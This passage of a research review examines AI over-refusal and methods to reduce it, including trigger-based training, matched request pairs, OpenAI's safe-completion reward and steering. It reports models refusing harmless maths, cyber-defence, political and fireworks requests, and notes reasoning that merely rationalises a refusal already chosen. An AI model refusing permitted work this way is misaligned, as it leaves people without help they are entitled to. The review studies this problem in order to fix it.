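### Training on the triggers

The proposed fix is to teach the model to answer the triggers. Xue and colleagues replaced the usual harmless training data, about 22,000 general examples from a dataset called Alpaca, with 248 examples built from the triggers. These are the results for the altered Llama 3:

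| Test | Before training | General examples | Trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM8K maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | over 99% | 59% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The trigger examples prevented many refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. The paper says its method reduces refusals to below their starting level, but this model's refusals remained above that level on all of these tests, and the model still refused most of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

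The general examples may be an unusually weak comparison. It is surprising that a model would refuse 96% of grade-school maths problems after training on 22,000 helpful answers, when Kim and Kim's Llama models trained on only 1,024 and still solved more than half of the GSM8K problems.

The method also worked with reinforcement learning that used a rule-based reward and a KL penalty, but it reduced safety more. With trigger examples, the model refused 57% of hard OR-Bench prompts and answered 25% of harmful SorryBench requests, compared with 98% and 8% with general examples.

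This trade-off depends largely on how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. When the team used trigger examples that could have one element missing, the Llama 3 model refused 55% of ordinary chat requests instead of 21%, but answered only 3.5% of the SorryBench requests. This is a reason to train on closely matched harmful and harmless requests (see the next section).

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so both sets of figures are approximate. For example, if a model declined a harmful request by giving only a rationale, the search would count the response as an answer.

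### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Security work is a good place to look for these effects outside the laboratory because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They counted 291 refusals (12.2%).

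Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (configuring a computer to resist attack), at 43.8%. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The team also listed 11 attack words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of these words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The paper calls the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they contain different requests from different tasks, so the words may not explain the whole gap.

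These rates are also uncertain because of how the team detected refusals. A program searched the responses for certain phrases and counted outright refusals, deflections and vague help together. The phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which would be normal in a helpful answer about malware, so the method could inflate the rates for exactly the tasks and words that stand out. In a check of 200 responses, the program labelled 50% as refusals and human annotators labelled 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds.

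Attack words also account for only a small part of the problem. The published percentages imply that about 5% of the requests contained one, and that these produced roughly one in eight of the refusals. When the team tried to predict refusals from attack words and claims of authorisation, they scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using embeddings of the whole request, they scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing a trigger hardly matters. Campbell's blog post on the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), puts more emphasis on individual words than these results support.

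Models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or authorisation, and 11.6% of the rest. Removing such mentions lowered the first rate to 13.7%. Llama 3.3, for example, refused to write a program that would try default passwords across a network for a "competition try-out", but outlined one when the wording changed to "challenge". The models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them too. The highest reported rate, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, appears to be based on only about ten requests.

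Every request came from a legitimate competition, so Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake. But the models could not verify where the requests came from, and a developer's policy might not allow a password-guessing tool for an unidentified user. Some of these refusals may therefore not strictly be overrefusals.

### Helpful answers that remain available

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Please refuse to answer me!* that when Qwen3-8B refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, "Sure" was still among its five most likely first tokens, with a probability of 0.41%. Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding, compares the model's token probabilities with and without an instruction to refuse, then uses the difference to make refusal more or less likely over the first ten tokens. Across three models, it cut refusals of harmless prompts by an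 average of 10.35 percentage points without reducing average refusals of malicious ones.

This shows that some refusals depend on the first few tokens and that the model can still give a helpful answer without retraining. It does not show that the whole refusal boundary is shallow. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so finding "Sure" on the list is weak evidence by itself. Gemma 2 also still refused 63% of the OR-Bench prompts with this method.

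## Training on pairs of requests close to the refusal boundary

In experiments by Xue and colleagues, harmless training requests prevented the most needless refusals when they closely resembled harmful ones. Other teams have applied the same idea without written feedback, by choosing requests close to the refusal boundary and training the model on which ones to answer.

### Why refusals spread to similar requests

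*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why closeness matters. Training a model to refuse a request x changes the probability that it refuses another request x′ roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how strongly a training step on x affects the model's output for x′. K is large when the model represents the two requests similarly, so training it to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

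The team measured K during safety fine-tuning with 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes was high from the start and hardly changed, so the fine-tuning did not teach the model to tell them apart. The analysis covers only the first token of an answer, but that token often determines whether the model refuses, as the previous section described.

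### An earlier method: POROver

One way to reduce overrefusal is to train the model to prefer answering harmless requests that look harmful. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) did this in *POROver*, using answers from a stronger model. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ordinary instructions and 20,000 harmful requests, then collected 2,013 harmless OR-Bench prompts that it refused. GPT-4o wrote eight answers to each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo removed any refusals, and a reward model picked the most helpful answer left. They then used DPO to train Phi-3 to prefer that answer to its own refusal. Another 166 pairs trained it to prefer safe responses when a request was harmful.

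Overrefusal on OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from 45.2% to 15.0%. The share of safe responses to 655 harmful prompts fell from 98.5% to 97.9%, a difference of about four prompts. In the conference version of the paper, Karaman and colleagues (2025) report a somewhat smaller gain, with usefulness rising from 57.6% to 82.1%.

### How RASS selects prompts

Karaman and colleagues had to generate and grade a response to every candidate prompt to find the ones Phi-3 refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that requires less computation, Representation-Aware Safety Sampling (RASS), which uses the model's internal representation of each prompt to pick out those it is likely to refuse.

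Mixtral, a language model with relatively few safety restrictions, first writes harmful requests in seven languages and 12 categories. It then rewrites each request as five prompts that sound suspicious but are harmless. In one of the examples that guide the rewriting, a question about how to break into a house becomes a question from someone who has lost their keys and urgently needs to get into their own house without damaging it. Other models filter out rewritten prompts that are still harmful.

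Pan and colleagues next run some of the harmless prompts through six Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 models and keep 120 per language that the models commonly refuse. These serve as anchors. For the model they want to train, the team records the internal state at the last token of each anchor and each harmful prompt, and compresses these states to a few dimensions. The steering vector, v, points from the average harmful prompt, h, to the average anchor, and has length 1. A candidate prompt at position c gets the score

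score = (c − h) · v / ‖c − h‖

The score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's direction from h and the anchors' direction. Suppose h is at (0, 0) and v is (1, 0). If the question about lost keys is at (3, 1), its score is 3/√10, or about 0.95. A prompt at (1, 3) scores about 0.32. RASS keeps the highest-scoring prompts in each category.

The score measures direction but not distance. A prompt at (30, 10) would also score 0.95, although it is ten times as far from the harmful prompts and perhaps no model would refuse it. The claim that RASS finds prompts near the boundary therefore depends on the team's plots, where the selected prompts lie between the harmful and benign clusters or close to the harmful one.

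### Small gains from RASS training

For training, Pan and colleagues selected 2,400 prompts, 200 from each category. They used DPO to make the model prefer GPT-4o's answer to its own, and compared the result with training on randomly chosen prompts from the same pool. They tested the models on OR-Bench's hard prompts and on MORBench, a benchmark of 8,400 prompts that they had selected with RASS. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused:

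| Model and test | Before training | Random prompts | RASS prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

RASS did better than random selection every time, but by at most 1.3 percentage points, or about 17 of OR-Bench's 1,319 hard prompts. Llama 2 still refused almost three-quarters of the 1,319 prompts.

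POROver achieved a drop of 30 points with a similar number of pairs, also using GPT-4o's answers. The models and starting points differ, but the choice of rejected answers may matter too. For POROver, Karaman and colleagues included a harmless prompt only if the model had refused it, so each of those pairs contrasted a refusal with a helpful answer. Pan and colleagues don't describe such a check, so some of their pairs may have used prompts the model already answered. Those pairs would have taught the model to write more like GPT-4o rather than to refuse less.

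The paper concludes that RASS reduces overrefusal while preserving safety, but it gives no results on harmful prompts after training. It also doesn't break down the effect of training by language. Its per-language tables compare sets of prompts, although one caption describes the figures as rates "before and after applying RASS".

Those tables do show how much the boundary varies between languages and models. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of MORBench's English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model tested refused about 2% in English, French and Japanese, and 1% in Italian. Pan and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in languages where their safety training is weaker. Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it refused English prompts most and about 90% of its training text was English.

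### A boundary within one topic

Pan and colleagues treat the boundary as a general line between safe and harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) define it for one deployment and one topic. Ω is the set of all requests on the topic, and H is the subset that the deployment's policy forbids. The ideal model refuses requests in H and answers all others. In their experiments, Ω is politics and H consists of requests for manipulation, propaganda or targeted persuasion. In practice, they define the boundary as the set of pairs of requests that share a subject and differ only in intent, one in H and one outside it.

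They train Qwen3-8B on its own answers, a method called self-distillation. For a harmful request, they add an instruction to refuse and use a separate model, WildGuard, to check that the answer is a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches Qwen3-8B to give that refusal to the request. For a harmless request, the model answers without the added instruction, and a KL penalty keeps its output close to what it was before training.

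With a single attempt per request, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 harmful requests, about 20% of the total. Dropping these requests could remove the hardest examples. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79.

Refusal training alone made the model refuse far too many safe requests. With the retried data, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9% to 85%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%, although all the training requests were political. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

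### What a model can learn from a matched pair

One of the published pairs is about the Australian Border Force. The harmless request asks what role the agency played in implementing Scott Morrison's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy "was malicious and deserves condemnation".

A simplified model of refusal shows why both are needed. Suppose the probability of refusing is σ(t + p), where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, t is the weight on the topic, and p is the weight on asking for persuasion, included only for requests for persuasion. Both weights start at zero.

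- Training on the harmful request alone raises t and p equally, because both features are present. When each reaches 2, the model refuses this request 98% of the time. It also refuses the factual question 88% of the time, because t alone is 2.
- Training on the factual question alone lowers t and leaves p at zero. When t reaches −4, the model answers the question 98% of the time, but it also writes the condemnation 98% of the time.
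- Training on both until the model gets each right 98% of the time gives t = −4 and p = 8. The topic now counts in favour of answering, and only the request to persuade leads to a refusal.

The two requests in a pair have the same topic, so the topic cannot be the reason only one of them deserves a refusal. Comparing the two therefore shows which feature matters, which can't be seen from either request alone.

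However, the requests in a real pair differ in more than intent. The Border Force question is paired with a command. The other published pair also contrasts a question, about Pakistan's democratic institutions, with a command to write an argument for disbanding its army. A model could get both pairs right by answering questions and refusing commands. To rule this out, a developer would need pairs that reverse the pattern, such as a command to summarise the refugee policy and a question asking for the most effective propaganda against it.

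### Results on held-out pairs

The team tested the models on 1,539 held-out pairs made from a separate set of political requests. In the main comparison, they added only the harmless request from each training pair, about 5,000 in total. The harmful requests were already in the refusal data, and a generator had derived the harmless ones from them.

The refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless request in each pair, and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful one. The model refused 443 fewer harmless requests and 64 fewer harmful ones. Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

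In another comparison, both versions of each model also trained on about 5,000 general harmless examples. This time the team tested a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, as well:

| Model and training | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general examples | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
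| Qwen3-8B, plus harmless halves | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, general examples | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plus harmless halves | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

The improvement on the harmless halves of the pairs is far larger than the differences between repeated training runs, which were at most 6.5 points on this measure. Models trained on general examples still refused most of the harmless political questions, so closeness to the harmful requests seems to matter. But the team did not try adding the same number of political questions without matching them to harmful requests, so the pairing may contribute less than the topic.

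The test also counts only refusals. The harmless question about Pakistan, for instance, refers to a 2019 military coup that never happened. A good answer would correct this, but one that treated the coup as real would score just as well.

### Does the correction carry over to other topics?

Training on the political pairs had almost no effect on results on XSTest, which covers many other subjects. Although refusals learned from political requests spread to unrelated harmless requests, the corrections mostly applied only to political requests. López-Ávila and colleagues also built a dataset on religion but have not yet tested a model trained on it, so the XSTest results are the best available evidence on transfer.

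Training on examples from many subjects seems to generalize better. López-Ávila and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 11,955 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games. This training did reduce refusals on XSTest, apparently by weakening the model's reaction to trigger words.

Lu and colleagues found stronger evidence of transfer by training on harmful and harmless prompts from many subjects before safety fine-tuning. Their method, DCR, uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 500 harmful ones to adjust a middle layer of the model so that its representations of the two groups are less alike. If their explanation of overrefusal is right, the refusals the model learns in ordinary safety fine-tuning should then carry over less from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them.

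On OR-Bench, which was not used in DCR training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of harmless prompts after safety fine-tuning alone and 71% with DCR. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 59% to 85%. Adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data instead gave 53% and 59%, so contrasting the two groups worked better than supplying more harmless examples. With DCR, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by one percentage point for Qwen and two for Llama. Answer quality also fell, with a judge model preferring the DCR models' answers to those of the ordinary fine-tuned models only about 46% of the time.

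### Who decides what counts as harmful?

López-Ávila and colleagues call the boundary "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth" and argue that the policies that set it should be transparent and accountable. In the Border Force pair, the right boundary depends on where the assistant is deployed. Condemning a government agency is an ordinary part of political debate, and a general assistant's policy might well allow helping with it. Refusing would then be overrefusal, whereas a public-sector assistant that must stay neutral would be correct to refuse.

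Researchers leave much of the decision to other models. A language model writes both halves of each pair from the researchers' description of what to refuse, and WildGuard checks the responses, although its developers did not design its categories for political persuasion. In RASS, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o judge which rewritten prompts are harmless. A developer who uses these methods without reviewing the labels may unknowingly adopt another company's refusal policy.

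The same techniques can restrict what a model answers. A developer only has to swap the preferred and rejected responses in DPO, or move a request into the refusal set in self-distillation. A government that wanted to suppress criticism of its border agency could use the published pair unchanged. The model would still answer factual questions about the agency, which might make the restriction harder to notice.

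Restricting a model may be easier than getting it to answer more requests. In the political experiments, refusal examples on one topic affected requests on many others, while harmless examples mostly helped with similar requests. The KL penalty on harmless requests can prevent new refusals, but it would tend to preserve the original model's existing refusals of harmless questions. POROver avoids this limit by taking its preferred answers from a teacher model, though the student then depends on which requests the teacher answers.

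## Rewarding safe, useful content instead of correct refusals

Training on matched pairs can improve the refusal boundary, but the model still chooses between answering and refusing, and for some requests neither is right. A question about a dangerous virus may call for a general explanation without a laboratory protocol, and a model that can only comply or decline will give too much information or too little. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as useful as the safety policy allows.

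### The problem with judging the request

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (a different team from the one behind *Beyond Over-Refusal*) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They illustrate the problem with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. When they asked, in the tone of an engineering exercise, for the battery, current and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave a full specification. When they asked for almost the same details but began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 only refused.

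A model rewarded for correct refusals reacts to what the user seems to intend, so a change of tone can change whether it answers. Someone planning an attack can get the details by sounding like an engineer, while a fireworks technician who writes bluntly is refused. Yuan and colleagues therefore judge the content of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

### Three kinds of response

The method builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about its written safety policy before answering. OpenAI adds the relevant part of the policy to a prompt, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes the new model on the remaining examples without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall the policy.

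For o3, the added instructions told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. For GPT-5, they offer three options:

- A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
- A safe-completion, when the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright. The model gives general guidance without operational detail.
- A refusal with redirection, when the model cannot safely fulfil even part of the request. It briefly explains why and suggests something else.

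The paper also calls the whole method safe-completion, so "partial answer" is a clearer name for the second option.

In one fine-tuning example, a user asks whether they can pay only for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, explains that this is illegal, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This answer is only slightly more useful than a bare refusal. The next stage, reinforcement learning, is meant to improve on such answers.

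### Why a bare refusal stops paying

For each answer to a safety-related prompt, one reward model scores safety, s, and another scores helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

An answer with no safety violation gets a safety score of 1, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a borderline violation gets a score in between. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by refusing with good reasons and offering relevant alternatives.

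Here are some invented scores for the fireworks request. The last column shows a simple reward for correct refusals, assuming that the policy labels this as a request to refuse:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness × safety | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Refusal that suggests asking the manufacturer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
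| General explanation without figures | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the reward is for refusing, the bare refusal gets the maximum score, so training doesn't favour a better answer. With the product as the reward, the bare refusal scores below 0.275, the average of the four answers, so reinforcement learning that compares sampled answers with their average would make it less common. If training also used a KL penalty with β at 0.1, the reward gap of 0.5 between the general explanation and the bare refusal would multiply the odds in favour of the explanation by about 150 at the optimum.

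Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets zero overall, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them instead, the full specification would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a dangerous answer would score almost as well as a refusal.

However, multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not strictly enforce the policy. An answer that includes a few mildly sensitive details and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get a reward of 0.72, more than the 0.6 for the fully compliant explanation. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but under this reward an answer with a small violation can outscore a compliant one if it is helpful enough. How often that happens depends on how sharply the safety score drops as an answer becomes more detailed.

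### A policy that allows partial answers

A model can only learn to give partial answers if the policy permits them. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, a model had to refuse any request that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. OpenAI replaced this rule with a test of "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not a usable procedure.

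The user's intent still matters under the new policy. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give other users.

### Results on requests from ChatGPT

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair came from a controlled experiment with a training setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One model received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, while the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training were the same. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic, but it is weaker evidence about the method's effect because the two models differ in many other ways.

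The team tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. About two-thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, sensitive information or sexual content. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table shows how the models with safe-completion training compared with the others:

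| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 vs o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 vs o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

In the controlled experiments, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably less serious, because both models with safe-completion training tended to produce less harmful content when they broke the rules.

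A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of the unsafe answers from GPT-5, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3.

### How strong is the evidence?

The largest gain in the controlled experiment was on malicious requests, partly because of the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, an answer that adds safety information scores 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives can score 3. Safe-completion training rewards a model for adding such information and alternatives, so a gain of about one point shows that the model learned to add them, but not that users found them valuable.

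The helpfulness averages can also be misleading because they exclude unsafe answers. Suppose an old model receives ten dual-use requests. It answers four fully and safely, answers three fully but unsafely, and gives three bare refusals. The safe answers score 4 and the refusals 1, so its average is 19/7, or 2.7. A new model gives the same four full answers and six partial ones that score 3, for an average of 3.4 and a measured gain of 0.7. If the three unsafe answers were also counted as fully helpful, the old model's average would be 3.1 and the gain only 0.3.

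Leaving those three answers out of the average makes sense, since helping someone build a weapon should not raise a model's score. But some of the people who received them may have a legitimate need for the details. The new model gives those people less help, and the average does not include their loss.

OpenAI trained o3 before it adopted the policy on meaningful facilitation and GPT-5 afterwards, so some of the difference between them may also come from the new policy instead of the new reward. The paper doesn't say which policy the refusal-trained model in the controlled pair learned, so that comparison may have the same problem.

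Human reviewers provide better evidence on some of these points. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared the two answers from each pair of models without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer:

| | Refusal-trained, controlled | Safe-completion, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
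| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

This test avoids the averaging problem because the reviewers compared answers to the same prompt, and it doesn't rely on a model as the judge. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer best balanced safety and helpfulness. But the published results combine all three kinds of intent, so many of the wins could come from malicious requests where the other model gave a bare refusal.

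Refusing a malicious request isn't overrefusal, so the most relevant evidence is the result for benign prompts, where the controlled experiment found only a small gain in helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues included harmless prompts in the biology test to measure overrefusal, but they reported scores for the whole set and no separate refusal rate. The claim that GPT-5 declines more helpfully has better support from their results than the claim that it declines harmless requests less often.

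### Less detail for the fireworks technician

Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the fireworks request that o3 had answered in full. GPT-5 apologised and declined to give specifications. It advised following the relevant standards, working under a licensed pyrotechnician and asking the manufacturer for its data. It offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template with no numbers.

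GPT-5's response is less useful to a licensed technician than o3's answer. It is closer to a refusal with redirection than to a partial answer, and GPT-5's reasoning includes the words "So we must refuse politely". Safe-completion training therefore gives some help to users whom o3 would have refused, but it may give less to users whom o3 would have answered in full.

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, acknowledges that the training makes models more conservative about potentially unsafe content even when they comply. OpenAI's policy treats the specification as too actionable, so the loss of detail is not overrefusal under that policy.

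The paper shows GPT-5's answer to the neutrally worded request but not to the blunter one. It also doesn't report a test with many such pairs, so it is unclear how much less the new model depends on tone.

These results concern how much content a single answer contains. The team did not measure how much the four answers to each prompt differed, so the results are not evidence about mode collapse, and GPT-5 might still give every technician the same checklist.

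### What later system cards report

OpenAI's more recent system cards compare successive models, which differ in many ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the reward. The cards also rely heavily on a measure that doesn't require an answer to be helpful. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026), the main metric for disallowed content is "not_unsafe", the share of answers that don't break the relevant policy, so a bare refusal counts the same as a safe, useful partial answer.

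The same card estimates how often unsafe content would appear in ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, rewrite the final reply. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Otherwise it found no significant change. This test is more realistic than a set of deliberately difficult prompts, but it still measures only unsafe answers.

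In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of the models, described additions to the biology training data along "refusal and overrefusal boundaries that were weak in previous models". Evidently the new reward had not made those boundaries unnecessary. The card gives the share of answers that were not unsafe for two sets of biology prompts:

| Model | Severe-risk prompts | Dual-use prompts |
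|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 95.4% | 94.5% |

The dual-use figures show no steady improvement, although safe-completion training was supposed to help most in this area. They also don't measure whether the safe answers were useful.

By September, safe-completion had become a heading in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI now calls its main metric the "safe completion rate", but still defines it much as before, as whether the model's response and actions avoid violating the safety policies. So a high rate doesn't mean that the model gave partial help. OpenAI assesses overrefusal separately in the card. It claims a Pareto improvement over earlier models and says that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, which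 matters because a partial answer full of warnings can be as frustrating as a refusal.

The card also extends the idea to agents. A model that can send messages or make purchases can cause harm even if its final reply is harmless, so OpenAI also checks the actions the model took. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful tasks and avoiding harmful actions.

OpenAI still judges users. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it trained Astra so that the model can refuse requests on more dual-use topics when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who send the same fireworks question could therefore get different answers. This could reduce overrefusal for most users, because the default refusal boundary need not be strict enough for the riskiest ones. Harmless users flagged by mistake would face more refusals.

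### Adding alternatives without retraining

Developers can also encourage more constructive refusals without further training. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) do this by changing a model's internal state as it writes. They first ask the model to refuse harmful requests in two styles, once with only a short refusal and once with an explanation and a safe alternative. They then take the average difference between the model's internal states in the two styles to get a direction associated with constructive refusals. They derive a second direction, which represents refusal itself, from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers.

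For each new request, the method measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with the refusal direction, and intervenes only if the average alignment is positive. It first steers the model mainly toward refusal, then gradually shifts toward alternatives. Kwon and colleagues report more constructive answers to harmful requests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, especially for models that otherwise give short refusals. They also report that the models maintained their performance on harmless tasks.

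A suggested alternative can itself contain harmful information, so the team also measures leakage, the share of answers with alternatives that are unsafe. If a model offers alternatives 80% of the time and 5% of those answers are unsafe, the rate of safe alternatives is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. This measure is stricter than OpenAI's safe completion rate because bare refusals don't count as successes. But the method is designed to improve the wording of refusals, not the model's judgement about which requests to refuse, so the model may still refuse a harmless request, only more politely.

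### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

Both of OpenAI's reward models score only the final answer. Deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason about the policy first, but this doesn't guarantee that the reasoning influences the decision. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 goes straight to the calculations when the fireworks request is worded neutrally. For the blunter version, it ends with "Under policy we must refuse. So we refuse." In both cases, the model seems to be reasoning in support of its first impression.

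Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model's safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for an answer it has already chosen. They contrast this with mathematics, where a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and recover. If a model could do the same with an ambiguous request, it would consider the harmful interpretation without committing to a refusal, and might then see that a harmless one is more likely.

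To look for this behaviour, they gave 1,000 harmful prompts to Olmo 3 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and two small Qwen3 models. They scored the reasoning and the answers with OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that rates text for several kinds of harm. Most of the reasoning stayed harmless. When the reasoning did become harmful, the answers tended to become more harmful too.

This is weak evidence that the reasoning only justifies an answer the model has already chosen. All the prompts were harmful, so a model that recognised this immediately had no reason to explore alternatives. The link between harmful reasoning and harmful answers would also appear if the reasoning determined the answer. The results do support the narrower claim that these models rarely start a harmful line of reasoning and then abandon it.

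### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar train a model to do exactly that. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns a reward for being harmful and the answer earns a reward for being safe:

reasoning reward = the smaller of 0.3 and the reasoning's highest harm score

answer reward = 1 − the answer's highest harm score

The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for making the reasoning more extreme. On harmless prompts, the reward is a helpfulness score from a general reward model and a judge that checks for refusals, with no reward for harmful reasoning. Half of the training prompts are harmless, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The KL penalty is weak (β = 0.001).

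The team first added the two rewards on harmful prompts and applied the total to every token. The answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. The team then stopped training on attempts whose answers were already fully safe. After this change, the reasoning became less harmful, because the model could raise the total most easily by making both the reasoning and the answer safe.

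The solution was to reward the reasoning and the answer separately. Here are three invented attempts at one harmful prompt. The last three columns show each reward minus the group's average, which the training algorithm, GRPO, then rescales and uses:

| Attempt | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Total vs average | Reasoning vs average | Answer vs average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.37 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
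| Harmless reasoning, safe answer | 0 | 1.0 | +0.07 | −0.20 | +0.27 |
| Harmful reasoning, unsafe answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.53 |

If the reasoning and answer share a single total reward, the third attempt teaches the model to avoid both, although only the answer was bad. Separate rewards encourage the reasoning and discourage the answer, so the model can learn to keep the reasoning but give a different answer. One model does this in a single pass, whereas WaltzRL uses a separate model to write feedback on drafts.

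### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

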